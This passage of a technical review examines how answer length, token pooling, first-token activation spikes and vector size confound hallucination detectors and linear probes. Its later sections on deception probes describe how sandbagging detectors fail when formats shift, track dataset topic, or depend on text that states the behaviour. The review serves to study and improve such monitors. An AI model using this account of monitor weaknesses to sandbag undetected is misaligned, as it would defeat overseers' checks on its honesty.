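| Eigenscore | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of the answer | – | – | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten samples | – | – | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of the ten lengths | – | – | 0.751 | 0.610 |

On Mistral, the mean length of the samples detects hallucinations better than every detector except semantic entropy. On Llama, it comes within 0.03 of Eigenscore and about 0.05 of semantic entropy. eRank is partly tied to length by construction, because the activations of an answer with T tokens can span at most T directions. A three-token answer therefore can't have an eRank above 3. Perplexity has no such built-in link, and its correlation with length has opposite signs on the two models.

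A correlation of 0.83 or 0.89 does not prove that Eigenscore works only through length, because between a fifth and a third of its variance is not linearly related to length. But a detector that needs ten samples and the model's activations should clearly beat a word count, and on Mistral Eigenscore does not. The AUROCs also need some caution because none is below 0.5, even for detectors close to guessing, which suggests that the study chose each detector's direction to fit the labels.

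The labelling rule had a much larger effect when the prompt contained no examples. Mistral often gave long answers despite the instruction to be brief, and only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers were correct under ROUGE, compared with 39.0% under the judge. Averaged over the three datasets, the length of Mistral's answer had an AUROC of 0.908 with the ROUGE labels, higher than any detector, but only 0.644 with the judge's labels. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell much less, from 0.782 to 0.712.

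Length still predicts errors under the judge's labels, but some of this may again come from the labelling. The study counts refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than an answer such as "Paris". With examples in the prompt, refusals made up about 27% of Llama's errors on NQ-Open and SQuAD. Refusals can't explain all of the effect, because Mistral refused only 11 of the 3,842 TriviaQA questions and length scored 0.729 there, its best result on any dataset in that setting.

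To isolate the effect of length, the study also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no facts. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.935 with one and 0.964 with four. It also rose on the other two datasets, to 0.948 and 0.919. Repetition doesn't make an answer more truthful, so the evaluation is clearly measuring something other than truth. The experiment doesn't show what caused the improvement, because repetition both lowers the ROUGE score and changes the detector's input. The starting values on two of the datasets match those for perplexity, which repetition tends to lower because repeated text is very easy for a language model to predict.

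### Comparing answers of similar length

Human labels avoid the problem with ROUGE. The RAGTruth dataset contains responses in which annotators marked every passage that the supplied documents do not support. But researchers usually count a response as hallucinated if it contains even one such passage, which gives long responses more chances to fail. If each sentence independently has a chance q of being unsupported, a response with k sentences is hallucinated with probability

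1 − (1 − q)^k

If each sentence has an independent 10% chance of containing an error, the chance that a response contains at least one error is 27% for 3 sentences and 85% for 18. The longer response is more likely to contain an error even though its sentences are equally reliable.

In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) sorted Llama 2 13B's RAGTruth responses into fifths by length and found that the hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest. Counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75 on these responses, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty measures they tested. When they compared only responses in the same fifth, token count's AUROC fell to an average of 0.54 to 0.57. This drop was inevitable because responses in the same fifth differ little in length, but the comparison is useful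 for testing whether a detector's AUROC drops too.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, provide the best evidence that length does not fully explain a trained probe's performance. They gave each RAGTruth response, with its question and documents, to a language model that had not written it. They averaged that model's activations over the response and trained a linear probe on 15,090 examples. With Qwen2.5 14B reading the responses, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 on 2,700 test responses, compared with 0.664 for length alone. They then divided the responses into tenths by length and compared hallucinated responses only with supported ones in the same tenth. The AUROC fell only to 0.881, so the probe kept about 97% of its margin over guessing.

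This comparison removes any advantage the probe gets from differences in length between the bands, whether or not the relationship is linear, but it doesn't remove other differences between the responses. RAGTruth mixes question answering, summarization and descriptions of structured data, with hallucination rates from 17.8% to 64.3%, and two responses of the same length can come from different tasks. The probe's AUROC, computed within each task and averaged, is 0.859, so controlling for task lowers it more than controlling for length does. Differences between tasks also explain part of the AUROC from length alone. Within tasks, that AUROC is 0.712 on question answering but only 0.515 on summarization and 0.482 on data descriptions, an average of 0.570.

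The comparison also does not show that the probe ignores length. A probe could rank responses well within every length band and still flag many long, correct ones when it uses a single threshold for all lengths. Separate AUROCs for each identity term in toxicity data have the same limitation. Reporting the false positive rate for each band would reveal the problem. This is particularly important for a probe on averaged activations, because averaging can itself encode length in the vector.

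A detector that passes the test on one model may fail it on another. Agnimo and colleagues found that two measures based on token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in all five length bands for Mistral 7B, but were near or below chance for both Llama 2 models. The strength of the length cue also varies between tasks. Averaged over the three models, token count had an AUROC of 0.49 on long articles and 0.70 on questions about things that don't exist. The correct answer to those questions is a refusal, and the longer responses are probably the ones that describe the invented thing.

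Length also explains little of the results in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026). The paper's "latent critic" is meant to detect tool calls in which an AI agent fills in details the user never gave, such as the date of a flight. Faulty calls made up 45% of the shortest quarter of calls and 70% of the longest, so sorting the calls by quarter alone would give an AUROC of about 0.59. The critic scored 0.966, 0.965, 0.980 and 0.955 in the four quarters, from shortest to longest.

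The longest quarter is a weaker control than the others because it covers calls from 174 to 854 characters, so length can still help there. In the longest tenth, the critic's AUROC was 0.865, but the uncertainty is large because there are only 31 calls. Unlike a probe, the critic adds trained weights that change the model's activations and then writes out which detail is unsupported. An ordinary linear probe in the same study had an overall AUROC of 0.782, but the comparison by length does not include it.

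### What a partial correlation holds fixed

Partial correlation is another way to separate length from correctness, but the result depends on which of the two is held fixed. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) detects wrong answers from the model's confidence at the first meaningful token of its answer. Confidence is high when the model puts most of its probability on one token rather than spreading it over many. On 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, with three models, this score had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for the best method based on comparing sampled answers.

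Longer answers tended to start with lower confidence, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.25. Gabriel and Wang then computed the correlation between confidence and length with correctness held fixed. For confidence x, length y and correctness z, the formula is

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

On PopQA, the correlation almost disappeared (−0.02 to −0.04). On TriviaQA, it remained at −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral, but was only −0.05 for Qwen. So even among equally correct answers, Llama and Mistral tended to start longer TriviaQA answers with less confidence.

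This calculation tests whether confidence tracks length among answers that are equally correct. Swapping y and z tests whether confidence predicts correctness among equally long answers, which is what matters for the detector. Suppose that confidence correlates −0.2 with length and 0.5 with correctness, and that length correlates −0.3 with correctness. The correlation between confidence and length is then −0.06 with correctness held fixed, while the correlation between confidence and correctness is 0.47 with length held fixed.

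Gabriel and Wang do not report that second number, but their raw correlations suggest it would be substantial. If confidence predicted correctness only through a linear link with length, the correlation between confidence and correctness would be the product of their correlations with length, which is at most 0.25 in absolute value. The paper's lowest AUROC, 0.727 for Mistral on TriviaQA, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 if the scores are normally distributed. Length is therefore unlikely to explain most of the detector's success, though a nonlinear link could contribute more than this calculation allows.

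### When errors make answers longer

Controlling for length can also remove real evidence of error, because an error may itself make an answer longer. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests two ways this might happen. A model may add context to make a false claim fit with the rest of its answer, and an early mistake may lead to further ones.

Suppose that 80% of false answers and 20% of true ones are long, and that a detector measures a tendency to elaborate that fully determines an answer's length. Its AUROC is 0.80 over all answers but 0.5 within each length band. The result within bands would suggest that the detector measures nothing related to errors, even though being wrong causes the elaboration it measures. The same happens if difficult questions cause both errors and long answers. A small drop within bands is therefore good evidence that a detector uses more than length, but a large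 drop has several possible explanations.

A detector meant only to flag doubtful answers can reasonably use length, as long as the relationship between length and correctness stays the same. That relationship may change, for example if users start asking for detailed explanations or the developer trains the model to be concise. The claim that activations encode truth needs evidence that does not depend on answer length, so the score within length bands is the better one to report for that claim, even if it is too low.

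Changing the length directly would help to decide between these explanations. A researcher could have the model state the same claim in 3 words and in 30, check that the longer version adds no new claims, and compare the probe's scores. Doing this for both true and false claims would show whether the probe responds to length itself, because only the length changes and not whether the claim is true.

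## Token position, pooling and vector size in activation probes

Length is easy to test as a baseline by counting the words in an answer, but it can also affect a probe through the way researchers prepare the input. A text of T tokens has T activation vectors at each layer, while most probes take a single vector. Researchers therefore choose which tokens to use and how to combine their activations. These choices affect how easily a linear probe can detect length and position, even when no word in the text indicates them.

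### From many activations to one vector

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes three common ways to pool activations across tokens. Last-token pooling uses only the final token's activation, which can summarize the text because each token receives information from all earlier ones. Mean pooling averages the activations. Max pooling, which the BiLSTM-max encoder also uses, helps when only a few tokens carry the signal but is sensitive to outliers.

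Some researchers average scores instead of activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token and then takes the mean. For a given linear probe, this makes no difference:

(1/T) · Σ (w·hₜ + b) = w·h̄ + b

Here h̄ is the average activation. Any length information in h̄ therefore affects the averaged scores too.

A probe can also learn which tokens to read. In attention pooling, a trained vector q gives each token the weight

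αₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / (exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·h_T))

and the probe classifies the weighted average. EleutherAI's *attention probes* also include trained weights for position, which lets a probe favour early or late tokens whatever they contain.

None of these methods is always best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested probes for truthfulness and sentiment on three models, and reading the last token separated the labels better than max pooling in all six combinations. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token was best for detecting environmental content, but max pooling was best for social and governance content. A higher score also doesn't guarantee a sounder probe, because if length predicts the label, a method can score higher by making length easier to read.

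### The very large vector at the first token

In many language models, the first token's activation is far larger than all the others. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes this mainly to the feed-forward block of one particular layer, which makes the vector hundreds or even thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. (A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.)

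*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains why this happens at the first position almost regardless of which token is there. Attention gives each token information only from itself and earlier tokens, and the first token has none before it. The attention block therefore applies the same linear transformation there in every prompt. This turns the vector towards a direction that the feed-forward block strongly amplifies.

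Llama's tokenizer puts the same start marker before every text. Nothing that comes later can affect the marker's activation, so this activation is identical for all texts and carries no information about them. But its share of an average depends on how many other tokens there are. Let the first activation be S·u, where u is a vector of size 1, and let the other activations have a size of about 1 and almost no component along u. The average is then

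h̄ = (S·u + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

and its component along u is about S/T. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report that the first token's relative size peaks at 310 in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. With S = 310, the component is:

| Tokens in the text | Component along u |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 1.55 |
| 400 | 0.78 |

A linear probe with w = u and b = −4 detects only length, giving a positive score to every text with up to 77 tokens and a negative score to every longer one. The full stop in averaged word vectors works the same way, but the signal here is about 310 times as strong.

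The average of the ordinary activations has a size of at most about 1, so differences in content can move it by at most about 2. Going from 50 to 100 tokens changes the length-dependent component by 3.1. Since the usual penalty on large weights favours strong signals, a probe trained on such averages will probably use length if length predicts the label. Many researchers rescale each number in the activation to the same spread before training, which reduces this advantage, but a probe can still detect length. The signal is also weaker in long texts, where going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens changes the component by only about 0.16.

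### What removes the length signal

Leaving the first token out of the average removes the S/T term, provided that no other token has a nearly as large activation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* finds that delimiter tokens can also have very large activations, because some of them attend mostly to themselves. If m such tokens remain, the average still contains mS/T, which depends on punctuation as well as length. Averaging only over a model's response already excludes the prompt's first token, so that token adds no S/T term.

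Another remedy is to scale every activation to size 1 before averaging. In an average over T tokens, the first token then contributes 1/T, which is 0.02 for 50 tokens and 0.01 for 100. This makes the signal much weaker but doesn't remove it, so it is safer to leave the first token out as well.

Scaling the average afterwards is a poor substitute. If the ordinary tokens contribute a component of size 0.5 at right angles to u, scaling reduces it to 0.08 in a 50-token text but 0.16 in a 100-token text, so the content appears twice as strong in the longer text.

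Averaging over tokens or reading only the last token does not remove position information that the model has stored. If some direction has the value c·t at the t-th token, the last token contains c·T and the average contains c·(T + 1)/2, so both depend on the length T. A model can also compute length without such a direction. If an attention head at the last token weights all T tokens equally, it multiplies what it reads from the first token by 1/T, as averaging does. Reading only the last token therefore avoids the very large vector but may not remove the length cue.

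Gahtan and colleagues show that the large vectors can change results. They averaged activations over 10,000 web passages and used the averages to measure how similar the layers of 16 models are. Fifteen models fell 20% to 44% below a reference value, while Gemma 3 12B was about 18% above it. Normalizing every token before averaging brought Gemma below the reference too. For Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the start marker widened the gap from 24% to 41%. The study compares layers and does not train probes, so it doesn't show how often probes use length.

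Published descriptions often omit details such as which tokens were averaged. Noël wrote 12 versions of one method for measuring test awareness, all consistent with the published description. They differed in whether they dropped the first token and blank tokens before averaging, which layers they searched, whether they shortened long prompts, and how they encoded line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other factor and over ten times as much as the choice of model. This figure covers all the choices together, so the effect of dropping the first token alone is unknown.

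Noël's directions still depended on the wording when they came from the last token instead of an average over tokens. The average similarity between directions from different wordings was 0.352 with the last token, slightly lower than with averaging, so averaging does not explain the dependence.

### Vector size as a cue

A vector's size could itself predict a label, for instance if a model produced larger activations for familiar names. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this with three linear probes, one given the full activation h, one only its direction, h/|h|, and one only its size, |h|. The tests covered seven models and four datasets about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent.

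| Dataset and model | Size only | Direction only | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.8 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.9 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 50.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Film reviews (IMDB), Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1 | 74.5 | 75.4 |

Across all 28 combinations, removing vector size changed accuracy by less than one point, and size alone gave an accuracy between 45% and 58%. This is good evidence that size is not the cue in these datasets. It is weaker evidence about length, because a vector's direction can also encode length. For example, a probe that relied on the S/T component could still work after each average was scaled to size 1.

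The result also may not apply to averages over whole prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation of the vector sizes was 8% of their mean at the last prompt token but 140% over all prompt tokens, compared with 7% and 479% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One token with a very large vector in each prompt can produce this much variation. With S = 310 and 50 tokens, the standard deviation would be about 600% of the mean.

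Vector size can still differ slightly between classes. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model's activations reveal when it learned something. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on facts about famous people in six stages, replacing each name with a random alias. Probes distinguished aliases in the first stage from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases they had not seen. All aliases had the same number of tokens and all test questions used the same template, which rules out length and layout as cues. When the model learned all the facts in mixed order, the probes scored 50%, so the aliases themselves did not distinguish the two groups.

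In a model trained in two stages, the average vector sizes for early and late aliases differed by 0% to 4.5%, depending on the token. The difference was largest at the last token, at 0.635 standard deviations. If sizes there are normally distributed with equal spread, a classifier using only size would be right about 62% of the time, so size is a usable but weak cue at that token. At another token, the average sizes were identical, and probes still reached about 70% accuracy.

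Krasheninnikov and colleagues also balanced the training data so that the activations for early and late aliases matched in size and five other statistics, such as their largest value. At eight of the last ten tokens, this lowered accuracy no more than randomly removing the same amount of data did. Their controls make it unlikely that size explains the result.

### Which token to read

Even a small change in which token a probe reads can alter its score. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B to distinguish short-term from long-term choices. Each prompt contained a question and one possible answer. When the question was what an organization should focus on, the short-term answer was "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and the long-term answer was "Culture-building and capability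 development". The dataset avoided explicit references to time.

They first read the activation at the last token of the whole prompt, a line break that the chat format adds after the label for the assistant's turn. This token was the same in every prompt, and the best probe scored about 93%. They then moved to the last token of the answer, such as the end of "development", and the best probe scored 99.2%. The activation at the line break clearly carried most of the distinction, since a probe can't get 93% on a balanced task from noise. But they describe the change as a correction and call the steering direction from the line break essentially noise, because it was less than a tenth as long as the new one.

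The difference between the two figures is also smaller than it seems. The test set was 60 of the 300 pairs, or 120 prompts, so 99.2% means one error and 93% means about eight. Each figure is the best result from 36 layers.

A probe at the last word of the answer can use that word directly. Accuracy there was already about 80% at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so the answer's final words probably reveal much of the label. A classifier given only the last word would show how much. The line break, like the fixed prompt ending in the reasoning-type probes, carries no information about the label by itself. The 93% accuracy there is therefore better evidence that the model carries the distinction forward to the point where it starts to reply. It still doesn't rule out word cues, because attention can carry those forward too.

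Without further training, the 99.2% probe scored above 95% on a second dataset in which the answers did mention time, as in "Products we can ship this quarter" and "Technologies that matter in 20 years". A cue peculiar to the first dataset would not transfer so well. However, Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that accuracy on the two datasets stayed close at every layer, including the first, so much of the transfer may need little more than word associations. The same language model also drafted both datasets.

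In another control, they shuffled the labels, and probes scored about 50%. A probe that relied on the last word would also fall to 50%, because shuffling breaks the link between the label and every cue. The result therefore does not confirm, as they claim, that the probes detect genuine temporal structure.

The probe classifies an answer that the researchers supplied, whichever token it reads. The model has not chosen between the two answers, so a high score shows that the activations encode what kind of answer the text contains, not which kind the model prefers.

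### Averaging in deception probes

Pooling matters more when the training and test texts have different formats. Deception probes often have this mismatch because researchers train them on one kind of dishonesty and hope they will detect others. One important target is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

In 2026, a researcher trained probes on role-playing dialogues from the safety lab Apollo Research and tested them on Apollo's sandbagging data, which has multiple-choice answers in a structured format. On five models, the AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so the probes usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. One reason may be that averaging activations over the whole response made the probes sensitive to its format.

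To test this, the researcher replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that stated only the selected answer. One probe was trained and tested on averages over all response tokens, and another on averages over the last four. After exploratory work on two other models, the researcher fixed the procedure and ran it on 912 responses with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change in AUROC |
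|---|---|---|---|
| All response tokens | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. Correcting an error in how the training dialogues were assembled changed this difference only slightly, to 0.395.

Pooling matters because it determines how much weight each token gets. In a 100-token response, the last four tokens make up 4% of an average over all tokens, and the reasoning and layout make up most of the rest. An average over only the last four tokens excludes the other 96 activations. A new format can therefore change the full average a great deal and the last-four average very little, although even the last four activations can reflect earlier text.

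The experiment does not show that format caused the reversed rankings, because the fixed sentence also removes the reasoning that the deception labels were based on, shortens the response and puts the answer near the end. Removing only the structural tags made no meaningful difference in the exploratory tests. On Gemma 2 9B, even the fixed sentence had almost no effect when all tokens were averaged. The two rows of the table also come from separately trained probes. With the fixed sentence, both probes scored below 0.5, so neither pooling method produced a working detector.

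The probes may also have picked up on which dataset each question came from. Sandbagged answers came mostly from WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and honest ones mostly from MMLU, so a score based only on the source dataset had an AUROC of 0.946. A probe that responded to this difference in topic with the wrong sign could easily score 0.22 without detecting anything about honesty. The researcher does not know whether the probes used this cue. The pattern in the table also appeared within each dataset, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't, because there were just 21 deceptive MMLU answers and 29 honest WMDP answers.

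### Tokens that state the behaviour

Some tokens come from text that explicitly states what the probe is supposed to detect. For example, a system prompt may include an instruction to underperform, or the model may write in its reasoning that it will give a wrong answer. A probe applied to these tokens can succeed by recognizing the statement, which a person reading the text could also do. Developers want probes mainly for cases where the text does not reveal the behaviour.

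Boxo and colleagues, in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, tested probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Filtering out the tokens that gave the behaviour away lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, close to chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

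Filtering may understate the problem because it removes only a token's own activation from the probe's input. Later tokens have already received information from that token, so a probe can still detect an instruction to sandbag from their activations. The specially trained models avoid this difficulty because their outputs don't state the behaviour. However, the extra training may have changed how these models represent the behaviour, and a low score could partly reflect that change. An attention probe may be especially prone to the shortcut because its trained weights can single out the one sentence that states the behaviour.

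These comparisons remove the statement but keep the behaviour. It would also be informative to test the opposite case, in which a model discusses sandbagging in its reasoning, decides against it and answers as well as it can. A probe that flags such a response is detecting the topic of sandbagging, whichever tokens it reads.
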